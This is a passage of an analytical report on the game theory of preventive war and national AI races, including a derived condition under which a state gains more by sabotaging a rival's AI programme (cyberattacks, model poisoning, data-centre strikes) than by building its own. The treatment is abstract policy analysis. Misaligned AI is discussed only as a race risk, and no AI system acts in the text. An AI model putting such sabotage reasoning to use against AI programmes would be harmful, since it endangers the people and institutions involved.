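| A attacks in the first period | 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 | 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 |
| A waits: first period, at most | 100 | 100 |
| A waits: second period | 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 | 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 |
| A waits: total, at most | 120 | 100 |
| What A does | Waits, if B offers enough | Attacks |

B can concede enough to satisfy A under the smaller decline, but not under the larger one, even if B gives up everything it can in the first period.

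In the second case, war gives A 130 and B only 50. Both would be better off if B handed over the whole stake now and 40 later, which would give A 140 and B 60. But once the second period comes, A has nothing to gain by fighting, so B can take the full 100. A knows this in advance and cannot rely on B's promise of 40. Fearon points out that A has a commitment problem too. If A could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, B would have no reason to worsen them, but nobody would believe A would fight with only one chance in ten of winning.

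Fearon stresses that a declining state A attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival B is stronger, not because it expects B to attack later. In his example, the 1991 war over Kuwait, Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it could have used its control of oil to drive hard bargains. This makes preventive attacks harder to avoid by reassurance, since A may believe B's honest promise never to attack and still fear the terms B will later demand.

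### What speed does, and what the cost of war does not

Speed matters because a slow decline gives the states time to adjust their bargain. Suppose now that the stake is worth 100 a year for ten years, and A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in equal steps over that time. A can expect 590 from attacking at once. If it waits a year, it can get up to 100 in that year and enter the second year with a position worth 500, for a total of up to 600. B can therefore persuade A to wait, and the same is true in each later year.

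If the whole fall comes after the first year, attacking is still worth 590, but waiting is worth at most 100 plus 260, or 360, so A attacks. The fall is no larger than before, and it did not break the peace when there were only two periods. But now A would face nine years of bad bargains, and B has only one year in which to compensate it.

A higher cost of war does less to prevent this than we might expect from Powell's 1991 model. In the earlier two-period case, where A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3, doubling the cost of war to 20 lowers the value of attacking from 110 to 100. It also lowers the value of waiting from 120 to 110, because B knows that A is less willing to fight and will offer it less later. Waiting is still better by 10, as it was before. But when A's chance falls from 0.7 to 0.1, a cost above 40 would make A wait, since B cannot push A's later share below zero.

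Fearon's own model has no last period and gives a more general condition. The declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, C is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight states give next period's payoff relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9, C is multiplied by only 0.01. As long as the declining state could still credibly threaten to fight later, patience makes it more willing to attack now. Patience has the opposite effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it makes cooperation easier.

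Powell later argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several explanations for war that seem different. Roughly, fighting becomes rational when the shift in one period is worth more than what the two sides would save in that period by keeping the peace. This condition is useful because it accounts for how fast power shifts, which talk of "rising powers" often leaves out.

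### How often has this caused wars?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon quotes the claim but draws a more cautious conclusion from the best-known case, in which German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pressed harder in the Balkans, which Austrian leaders thought would endanger their empire from within. Russia might have wished to promise restraint to avoid a war, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger, so making it would have achieved little.

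At the start of the crisis, German leaders nevertheless seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon therefore thinks the fear of decline made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. He also cites Jack Levy, a scholar of the causes of war, who argued that preventive motives are rarely sufficient to cause a war. This seems right, since many states have declined relative to a rival without attacking it.

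One reason may be that a rising state can limit its own rise. In the two-period example, suppose B gives up enough of its new strength that A's chance of winning falls only from 0.7 to 0.45. A would then get 35 in the second period, so B could keep the peace by giving it a little over 95 in the first. B would end up with almost 70, compared with 50 from war. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as this kind of self-restraint. States that gained territory were expected to let others gain some too, which reduced the temptation to attack them.

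Compensation works best with things a state can hand over but not easily take back, such as a province or a fortress. A promise to stop research is much weaker, because B keeps its scientists and their knowledge and can start again once A's chance to attack has passed.

### The advantage of striking first

States can also face a commitment problem when neither is rising, if whoever attacks first gains a large advantage. Suppose two states have a single dispute over something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If striking first makes no difference and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from war, so both prefer any deal that gives each side between 40 and 60. If the first to strike wins with probability 0.55, each expects 45 from a surprise attack, and the range of acceptable shares shrinks by half, to between 45 and 55. At 0.65 each expects 55, and no division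 of 100 gives both of them that much.

Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. The European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914, and even in the crisis their leaders did not conclude that one side would want to attack no matter what they agreed to. He thinks the advantage of striking first more often aggravates other causes of war by leaving fewer agreements that both sides would prefer to war.

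He also separates this advantage from other things people mean when they say that technology favours the offence. The technology might make attacking cheaper than defending, which narrows the room for a bargain but creates no commitment problem. Or it might make total victory and total defeat both more likely and stalemate less likely, in which case states that care most about survival may become more cautious. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) extends Fearon's 2018 model and argues that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under some conditions. A technology that favours attack therefore does not necessarily give rivals more reason to fear each other's gains.

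### When gaps matter for military reasons

A state has good military reasons to worry about a rival's gains when force is usable, the gains would shift the balance of power greatly and quickly, and the state could not easily counter the shift. Analysts can investigate each of these conditions, though not always in time for the findings to be useful.

Force is usable if a state can expect to gain from fighting or threatening to fight. Between the United States and Canada, very large differences in growth would not matter much, because neither could gain enough from war to justify fighting. But force can be usable short of full war, so a state that would lose far too much by going to war may still find sabotage worth considering. In the case where A's chance falls from 0.7 to 0.1, suppose a covert operation would reduce A's payoff by 5 but hold its later chance at 0.5. If B did not retaliate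 and still offered everything it could in the first period, A would get 100 + 40 − 5 = 135, more than the 130 it gets from attacking.

The size of the shift means the change in each state's chance of winning a war, which can be very different from the change in wealth. B might double its income and hardly change its chance of defeating A, or make one discovery that changes it completely. The states' starting positions also matter, because in the two-period example A attacks only if its present chance of winning plus the coming fall in that chance is greater than one. A state that would probably lose today never meets that test, however quickly it is falling behind, so the states with most reason to consider a preventive attack are those that are still ahead.

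Whether a shift in power counts as fast depends on how quickly the states can renegotiate and how quickly the threatened state can rearm. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century and kept growing for decades afterwards, and Britain had time to settle a series of disputes without a war. Britain would have found it much harder to accommodate a rise of the same size in two years. Some people expect AI to produce shifts closer to this faster kind.

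A cheap way to counter a rival's forces can make the other conditions harmless. A state whose nuclear weapons would survive a first strike can fall behind in tanks and aircraft without becoming easy to conquer. An ally, or a defensive weapon that costs less than the weapon it stops, may serve the same purpose. Morrow's argument is strongest in this case, because the threatened state can spend part of its smaller share of the gains on protecting itself.

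Governments may not attack even when several conditions for doing so seem to hold. Only the United States had nuclear weapons until 1949, and it could foresee that the Soviet Union would build its own. Some Americans urged a preventive war, but the government did not start one. Force may have been less usable than the monopoly made it seem, because the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American leaders also had moral and political objections to starting such a war, which none of these models includes.

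## What makes a technology positional, and how far AI is

If A worries about B's gains because of what B could do with them, A should worry more about some technologies than others. Improvements in B's missile guidance threaten A directly, while improvements in its weather forecasting mostly do not. AI can improve both, so A's attitude to B's AI programme should depend on what B is likely to use it for.

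### Positional goods and the doubling test

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes and suburban land. A growing economy can provide every household with a car but not with an unspoilt view, because each new house spoils the view from the others.

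Many later writers call a good positional if its value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. A state's capability is positional in this sense if its value depends on how it compares with what rivals have. Such a capability need not be scarce in Hirsch's sense. Countries can build as many tanks as they can afford, but an army's tanks are worth much less if its enemy has twice as many.

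The political scientist Randall Schweller applied Hirsch's idea to great powers in his 1999 essay "Realism and the Present Great Power System". Great powers compete for prestige, leadership and spheres of influence, and they cannot all have more of these at once. Economic growth can settle a quarrel over wealth by giving everyone more, but it may worsen a quarrel over rank, since a state that grows richer often wants a higher rank.

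One way to test whether a capability is positional is to ask whether each side would be better off if both sides' capability doubled. Suppose A and B each have 10 units, and each values its position at its own capability minus ψ times the other's, where ψ is the rivalry weight. If ψ is 0.3, doubling raises the value of each state's position from 7 to 14. If ψ is 1, the value stays at zero. If ψ is 1.5, it falls from −5 to −10, so both states would prefer that neither had improved. Some real technologies seem to fit this last case, although Grieco's formula rules it out by keeping ψ below 1.

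The test works best when the two sides start out roughly equal. If A had 20 units and B had 10, doubling both would widen A's lead from 10 to 20, so A would benefit even if it cared only about the lead.

| Technology | A use in which doubling helps both | A use in which it helps neither |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Protecting each population, which also slows the spread of disease between them | Protecting soldiers before a biological attack on the other side |
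| Weather forecasting | Warning of storms and planning harvests | Choosing the best day to invade the other |
| Code-breaking | Reading the messages of criminal gangs | Reading each other's military messages |
| Missile defence | Stopping a missile that a third state launches | Stopping the other's retaliation after a first strike |
| General-purpose AI model | Diagnosing disease or designing better batteries | Planning attacks on each other's networks |

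Weather forecasting, which looks like the least positional technology on the list, became positional in June 1944. Allied forecasters spotted a short break in the storms over the English Channel, while German forecasters, who had fewer observations from the Atlantic, expected the bad weather to rule out a landing. If both sides had forecast equally well, the Allies would have lost much of their surprise.

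Missile defence can leave both sides worse off. Suppose A and B each have 100 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 80 of the victim's, leaving 20 to fire back. If the attacker's defences stop 10 of those, the other 10 get through, which should deter almost any government. If both states double their defences, none get through. Each could then strike first without suffering retaliation, and each knows that the other could too. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences by treaty in 1972, partly for reasons like this.

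The result is harder to predict with code-breaking. If A and B both read twice as many of each other's messages, each learns more and gives away more. Both may lose if a secret is worth more to the state that keeps it than to the one that steals it. But both could gain if each learned that the other was not planning to attack.

A country can export its weather forecasts without sharing its code-breaking abilities. The civilian and military uses of a general-purpose AI model are much harder to separate, because the ability to write good software is useful to both hospitals and intelligence agencies. A therefore has to judge B's AI capability as a whole. Suppose ψ is zero for civilian uses and 0.9 for military ones. If military uses make up a tenth of the capability's value, ψ is 0.09 overall. If they make up half, it is 0.45. Two analysts who agree on ψ for every use of AI could still disagree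 about how positional it is overall, because they give military uses different shares of its value.

### Why a strategic technology need not be positional

Governments usually call the technologies they compete over "strategic", often without defining the word. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

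Importance is the asset's military or economic usefulness. Externality covers the benefits and risks that a firm or a branch of the armed forces ignores in its own decisions, which gives the state a reason to step in. Nationalization is the extent to which those benefits or risks fall on one nation and not on its rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

The three factors are multiplied together, so a zero on any one makes the product zero. Machine guns are important, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they score low on externality. Publications in basic science are important and have large externalities, but rivals can read them too, so they score low on the third factor. Aircraft engines score high on all three, since newcomers need years of costly experience to catch up with leading producers.

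Nationalization is the factor closest to positionality, but it measures who receives a benefit, not whether one state's benefit hurts another. Railways mostly enriched the country that built them, but a denser American network did not make France poorer. A technology can also be positional without being strategic. Ding and Dafoe would not call machine guns strategic, yet doubling the stocks of two hostile armies would make neither safer. A government that treats every strategic technology as positional will therefore mistake some of its rivals' losses for its own gains.

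Ding and Dafoe describe three sources of strategic importance, and each has different consequences for rivals:

- **Cumulative advantages.** Early leaders gain experience or customers that newcomers struggle to match, as with stealth fighters.
- **Infrastructure.** A technology such as electricity improves many industries or military systems at once, and its developers capture only part of the benefit.
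- **Dependency.** A few suppliers control something essential and could cut it off. Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates before the First World War, and a British blockade then kept them from German explosives factories.

AI has all three features, but Ding and Dafoe thought infrastructure was the most central. This suggests that much of AI's value is not positional, just as one country can electrify its factories without reducing another's power supply. Cumulative advantages give A more cause for concern, because a small lead for B today might grow until A cannot close it.

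Their account of radar shows that comparing equipment alone can misidentify which country holds such a lead. Germany had the more advanced radar at first, but its navy did not share the work with its air force. When British bombers raided Germany at the start of the war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off to meet them. Britain was ahead because it had connected its less advanced radar to a working air defence system.

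In 2020, they also expected AI to take decades to spread effectively if it followed the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies. That forecast now looks too slow. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) cites a survey of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter said they made at least moderate use of AI agents, systems that can act on their own.

### Five races

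Jackson, writing for the American research organisation RAND, divides national competition over AI into five races, following earlier RAND work by Kahl and Mitre and by Predd. One is the race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all of the mental work that matters to an economy or an army. Jackson does not use the doubling test, but applying it to the five races shows how little they have in common.

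| Race | If both states did twice as well |
|---|---|
| Developing AGI | Both might have it sooner, but only one could be first |
| Adopting AI across the economy | Both would be richer |
| Dominating the global AI ecosystem | Two states with 40 per cent of the market each could not both have 80 |
| Using AI for military power and intelligence | Most of the gains would cancel out |
| Avoiding a race to the bottom in safety | Both would be safer, since one state's AI disaster could harm the other |

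The ecosystem race is positional in Hirsch's original sense because total market share is fixed, but a smaller share of a fast-growing market may earn a country more than a larger share of a small one. The military race isn't entirely positional either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that AGI could help states monitor arms control agreements and might let them make binding commitments. Such commitments could ease the commitment problem that makes declining states consider attacking, though the article notes that they could also be used for coercion.

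Jackson mainly argues that finishing first matters less than a country's total benefit over time, after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose advanced AI is worth 10 units a year to any country that has it. Country A gets it two years before country B but loses 6 units a year to accidents, while B is more careful and loses 3. A then gains 4 a year and B gains 7, so B's total overtakes A's less than five years after A gets the technology. How well each country manages risk could therefore decide which benefits most.

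In this example, being overtaken does not itself make A worse off. A still gains 4 a year after B passes it, as it would have if B had never built the technology. Comparing totals can make an activity look like a race even when no participant's total affects another's. B's progress would hurt A if B turned its wealth into weapons, or if B's accidents spread to A, a danger Jackson takes seriously.

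Developing AGI is the hardest of the five to classify, because its classification depends on what the first state to succeed could do with it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that losing the race is much less frightening if AI does not provide a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Formal models of an AI race mostly leave open whether AI would provide one and use a number in place of an answer.

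### Enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest of these models. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely.

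The parameter e measures a team's enmity toward its rivals, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's safe success as just as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than losing, because a winner expects s and a loser expects (1 − e)s. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so greater enmity means less safety. Safety is capped at 1. The table gives the formulas and the resulting risks for two teams when μ is 1.

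| What teams know | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster if e = 1 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e, where Δ is the winner's lead in capability | 67% | 42% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every row, but by very different amounts. Knowledge about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. This complicates the usual case for openness between rivals, because an inspectorate that reassured A and B about sabotage might also show them how close their race was.

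Enmity, e, can be high because a team hates its rival or because it expects the winner to take everything. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) model firms that promise to give a share τ of any enormous AI profits to good causes. The promise doesn't change how the firms feel about each other, but it gives them less to lose by coming second. It multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d measures how poor a substitute the donations are for winning, on the same scale as e. If e is 0.9, τ is 0.5 and d is 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.5.

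*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) presents a later model of two states that still includes enmity, along with the states' relative technical knowledge and the performance they must give up for safety.

### The winner's advantage

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) or observe a moratorium. A safe win is worth 1 to a state and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W plays the same role as e. The important change is that both states lose C in a catastrophe, and C can be greater than 1, so a state may fear catastrophe more than defeat.

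In their main examples, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so its safety level s is 0.85. Let L be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and let σ measure how uncertain the race is. If its rival pauses, the state also pauses when C is at least

W/(1 − s) × [1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)] × L − 1.

If its rival races, the state still pauses when C is at least

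sW/(1 − s) × [exp((1 − s)/σ) − 1] × L − 1.

For two equal states, with σ at 0.1, the formulas give these thresholds:

| | W = 1 | W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Lowest C at which it pauses even if its rival races | 8.9 | 5.9 |

When the winner's advantage, W, is 1, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if C is above 8.9. In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. A smaller W makes a moratorium easier to sustain, and if W were zero, neither state would have any reason to race.

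Unequal states can make different choices. If W is 1, C is 2 and the leading state would win nine times in ten, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard races because it has so little chance of winning otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion", which is slightly misleading because the laggard speeds up its own programme and does nothing to the leader's.

### A race without relative gains

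*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of F, and the second gets S, which is also positive because the second country benefits from adopting the technology. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. If only one accelerates, the other finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

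If B develops at the normal pace, accelerating raises A's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(F − S) and costs c. If B accelerates, both countries bear the cost anyway, so A should accelerate too. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma whenever

(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c.

If c is larger, the countries face a coordination problem, in which each will hold back if it expects the other to. With F at 100, S at 60 and x at 0.3, the threshold is a cost of 8.

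A version with many rounds adds the returns countries earn from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. Suppose c is 3, so that accelerating is worth 5 more than restraint if AGI arrives this year. If there is a 90 per cent chance that it doesn't, restraint holds as long as it earns each country about 0.6 more per year than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint has to earn 5 more per year. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when countries think AGI is close.

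Neither country in this model cares about relative gains. Each wants F because F is more than S, and only the difference between the two matters for the race. If F were 40 and S were 0, the countries would accelerate under exactly the same conditions as with 100 and 60, so an observer could not tell from the race alone which case they were in. But if a country considering sabotage could not build AGI itself, it would lose 60 by permanently stopping its rival from building it when S is 60, and nothing when S is 0.

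Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) briefly model geopolitical rivalry in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Each state wants security, which equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, with ψ above zero. In the model, aligning AI more closely with human intentions slows its growth, so both states cut alignment to the minimum, which is below the level that would be best for the world.

ψ does less in this argument than it seems to. A state that can only speed up or slow down has no control over its rival's capability, so ψ times that capability is the same whatever it chooses. It would race even if ψ were zero, because the formula rewards its own capability and contains no cost for poor alignment. Suppose racing by both states raises each one's capability from 10 to 12. With ψ at 0.5, the security of each rises from 5 to 6, and both prefer the race. The danger comes from the risk of misalignment,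 which the formula omits. ψ would begin to affect a state's choices if the state could also lower its rival's capability.

### Models in which a state can harm its rival

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as rivals that can sabotage each other. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it. Later games add "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and Root finds that each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes growing shared risks, such as misuse or misaligned AI.

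His result for repeated play is the opposite of Keohane's, but both can hold if a wonder weapon could end the contest before the other side can retaliate.

| Model | What represents the rival's success | What a state can do | Can it harm its rival's programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Enmity, e | Choose its own level of safety | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Winner's advantage, W | Race or pause | No |
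| Abraham and colleagues | The gap between first and second, F − S | Develop normally or accelerate | No |
| Catalini and colleagues | Rivalry coefficient, ψ | Trade alignment for speed | No |
| Root | The payoffs of each game | Cooperate or sabotage and, in a later game, strike first | Yes |

The first four models can therefore show when states would cut corners or accept a moratorium, but not when a state would rather attack a rival's data centre than build its own. Unsafe racing can hurt a rival, but only through a disaster that also hurts the racer.

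### Where the numbers come from

None of these models uses a measured value for the harm a rival's success does. Armstrong and colleagues set enmity at 1 and 0.5 to illustrate its effect, and Roussel and colleagues do the same with a winner's advantage of 1 and 0.7. Catalini and colleagues assume only that ψ is positive, and Abraham and colleagues leave their payoffs as letters. Root's conclusion also depends on payoffs that make sabotage the better choice whatever the rival does. The most pressing question is whether real governments face such payoffs.

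There is better evidence for the risk of catastrophe. The 15 per cent figure in the moratorium model is based on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a one in ten chance of human extinction or a similarly severe disaster. Roussel and colleagues also cite polls, open letters and new government institutes as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, and infer that a moratorium may be closer than it seems.

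That inference is shaky because C is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning, and the polls track only the fear of losing control. News of a more powerful AI may make people more afraid of losing control of it and also more eager to own it first. If the fear and the value of winning both doubled, C would not change.

Forecasts of AI's economic value also don't measure the gap between countries. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates of 17 to 26 trillion dollars a year worldwide. With a total of that size, the gap between first and second could be huge or almost zero, depending on how easily other countries can adopt what the leader builds. It may also depend on which country leads, since, as they note, the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models and China on putting models to wide use.

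Research on how knowledge spreads is more relevant to the models. Ding and Dafoe cite a study by the economist Wolfgang Keller, who found that the benefits of research still weaken with distance, but about 20 per cent less than they used to. If AI follows that trend, a state that comes second will get a fair share of the economic gains, and W for civilian uses should be well below 1. The trend is a poor guide for military uses, because a government has a strong reason to stop a useful weapon from spreading.

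## The condition under which sabotage pays more than progress

The models of an AI race do not specify how effective sabotage must be before a state prefers it to progress. We can work this out by combining Grieco's formula from *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* with the economists' distinction between effort and sabotage. The resulting condition is this report's own synthesis.

### One budget with two uses

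Suppose one unit of effort, say a million dollars and the staff it pays for, can either add *a* units to A's AI capability or remove *b* units from B's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists forms the sabotage could take, from cyberattacks and model poisoning to destroying data centres or chip supply chains, and *b* will differ for each. Because *b* is an average over successes and failures, an operation with a one-in-four chance of destroying 12 units has a *b* of 3.

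Grieco's formula, once divided by 1 + k, values an outcome at A's own gain minus ψ times B's, where ψ = k/(1 + k) is the rivalry weight. A unit of effort is therefore worth a to A if it goes on progress and ψb if it goes on sabotage. Sabotage pays more when

b/a > 1/ψ.

| Gap sensitivity (k) | Rivalry weight (ψ) | b/a above which sabotage pays more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 5 |
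| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.1 |

In the example at the start of this report, A could use the last part of its budget to raise its own capability by two units or lower B's by three. The ratio of B's loss to A's gain is 1.5, so A should attack only if its k is above 2. If its k is 1, A cares a good deal about the gap but still does better to build.

Since ψ is always below 1 here, the threshold is always above 1, so sabotage has to remove more than building would add.

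The threshold falls mostly at low values of k. Raising k from 0.25 to 1 lowers it from 5 to 2, while raising k from 4 to 10 hardly changes it. Between bitter enemies, then, the choice depends mainly on how well sabotage works, and a more precise estimate of their hostility would add little. If A's k is 1, a new way into B's data centres that raised b/a from 1.5 to 3 would make attacking a better choice than building. If b were even slightly smaller than a, no increase in hostility could have that effect.

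All this assumes A values a lead as much as it dislikes falling behind. A state that only dislikes falling behind has no reason to sabotage a rival while it is ahead and expects to stay ahead, because a wider lead is worth nothing to it. Once it is behind, the thresholds in the table apply in full.

### A rivalry weight above 1

Grieco's formula keeps ψ below 1, but a state could have good reasons for a higher value. B's capability might let it build a weapon that A cannot block, however good A's own technology becomes. If each unit of B's capability threatens A with 1.5 units of damage, ψ is 1.5 and the threshold drops to about 0.67. Suppose a million dollars would either add 3 units to A's programme or remove 2.5 from B's. A would choose sabotage, which is worth 3.75 to it compared with 3 for building, although building would shift the gap further in A's favour.

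Such a state would give up a unit of its own capability to remove one from its rival. It may do so out of fear of a weapon against which there is no defence, rather than out of spite. Arms control also becomes more attractive when ψ is above 1, because the doubling test works in reverse and both states gain from a treaty that takes the same amount from each. The states with the lowest threshold for sabotage therefore also have the most to gain from equal cuts, if they can enforce them.

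### Spillovers and retaliation

A rival's progress can also change a state's income directly. B's researchers may publish a method that A's firms use, or B's firms may take A's customers. The spillover, s, is the effect of one unit of B's output on A's income, and it can be positive or negative. When A destroys a unit of B's capability, it gains ψ from the smaller gap and gives up s.

Retaliation is a further cost. Let r be the loss A expects from it for each unit of effort A puts into sabotage, measured in units of A's own capability. Sabotage then pays more than progress when

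b(ψ − s) − r > a.

With no retaliation, the required ratio is 1/(ψ − s):

| Spillover (s) | ψ = 0 | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.95 |
| 0 | None | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | None | 4 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | None | None | 3.33 |

With ψ at 0.5, a spillover s of 0.25 doubles the required ratio from 2 to 4. If the spillover is 0.5 or more, no ratio is high enough, because A loses at least as much income as it gains in position. Sabotage would then not benefit A even if it were free and carried no risk. Fairly modest spillovers can therefore protect a rival that A dislikes quite strongly, though what determines s for AI is a separate question.

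The first column shows that a state can have reason to sabotage a rival without caring about relative gains. When ψ is zero, A does not care about the gap, yet it will still sabotage B if s is negative and the ratio is high enough. John H. Patterson, whose salesmen talked customers out of buying rival cash registers, wanted his competitors' customers and need not have minded if those competitors prospered. Analysts should not count such a motive twice. If A dislikes B's progress because it reduces A's export sales, that loss belongs in s, and ψ should cover only the dislike that remains.

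Retaliation raises the threshold by an amount that depends on the sizes of a and b, not just their ratio. If A has a ψ of 0.5, no spillover and an a of 2, b has to exceed 4 without retaliation. If B would identify A as the attacker one time in four and would then do 8 units of damage, r is 2 and b has to exceed 8.

Chowdhury and Gürtler cite laboratory experiments in which contestants retaliated against saboteurs, and the prospect of retaliation deterred sabotage. They also cite an experiment by Bolle and colleagues in which players could retaliate against retaliation, and destruction could escalate until everyone reached the worst possible outcome. A government that expects only one retaliatory strike may therefore have set r much too low.

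r includes only the extra damage that an attack provokes. B faces the same choice as A, and if B's ratio is above its threshold, B is probably sabotaging A already. A then has less to lose by attacking, because holding back would not stop B's sabotage.

### Why most saboteurs would also build

Research and sabotage usually both have diminishing returns. A's first million dollars of research goes to the most promising ideas, and its first million of sabotage to the worst-defended targets. The condition then applies to the next unit of effort rather than to the whole budget. Applied to the whole budget, it would imply that A should spend everything on whichever activity is better, which states rarely do.

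The table shows what each successive unit achieves in a made-up case with ψ at 0.5.

| Unit of effort | Added to A's capability | Removed from B's | Value to A of the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| Second | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Third | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Fourth | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Fifth | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At first b/a is 1.6, below the required 2, so A starts by building. After two units, another unit of building would add only 7, while a first unit of sabotage would still remove 16. The ratio is now about 2.3, so A spends its next unit on sabotage. With a budget of five units, A does best to spend three on progress and two on sabotage, for a total of 40, compared with 34 if it spent everything on progress. With a budget of two units, A would not use sabotage at all.

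Chowdhury and Gürtler's general rule for contests is that a player increases sabotage until the cost of a little more equals the benefit. They assume that each extra unit of sabotage costs more than the last, which has much the same effect as diminishing returns. A state that does some sabotage may therefore still be putting most of its money into its own programme, so we cannot infer from one attack that it has given up on progress.

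The mix also depends on whether A can keep building. Suppose B's export controls kept A from buying enough chips to use more than two units of effort productively. A would then put the other three into sabotage. Such controls may slow a rival, but they also lower its a, which gives it a stronger reason to sabotage the state that imposed them.

Returns do not always diminish, however. Half a break-in, for example, may achieve nothing. Suppose an operation takes three units and removes 40 from B's capability, but only when complete. A should judge the operation as a whole, because the first unit achieves nothing by itself. The full operation is worth 20 to A, while the last three units of building would add 7 + 5 + 3 = 15, so A attacks.

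### Competing for a fixed prize

In contest theory, A usually wants to harm B because they are competing for a prize, rather than because of the preferences, fear or spillovers discussed so far. Suppose A produces 100 units and B produces 80. They share a prize of fixed size in proportion to their output. A can either add 10 units to its own output or remove 10 from B's.

| What A does | A's share of the fixed prize | What A has if each side simply keeps its output |
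|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55.6% | 100 |
| Adds 10 to its own output | 57.9% | 110 |
| Removes 10 from B's output | 58.8% | 100 |

Sabotage gains A slightly more than progress does when the two sides compete for a fixed prize, but it gains A nothing when each side keeps what it makes. A's attitude toward B is the same in both cases, and A does not care about the gap between them for its own sake.

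For small changes in output, removing one unit from B is worth as much to A as adding 1.25 units to its own output, which is the ratio of A's output to B's (100/80). A therefore acts as though its ψ were 1.25. B acts as though its ψ were 0.8. Adding 10 units to its own output would raise B's share from 44.4 to 47.4 per cent, while removing 10 from A would raise it only to 47.1 per cent. In this kind of contest, the leader has the stronger relative incentive to sabotage, and its ψ is above 1 even without hatred or an undefendable weapon.

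The result depends on the prize staying the same size. If the prize were the two sides' combined output, sabotage would raise A's share from 55.6 to 58.8 per cent but shrink the total from 180 to 170, leaving A with 100 either way. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that every model of sabotage they survey holds the total probability of winning fixed, although this need not be true of patent races or advertising. The assumption seems at least as doubtful for AI, where much of the value comes from using the technology rather than from finishing ahead of a rival.

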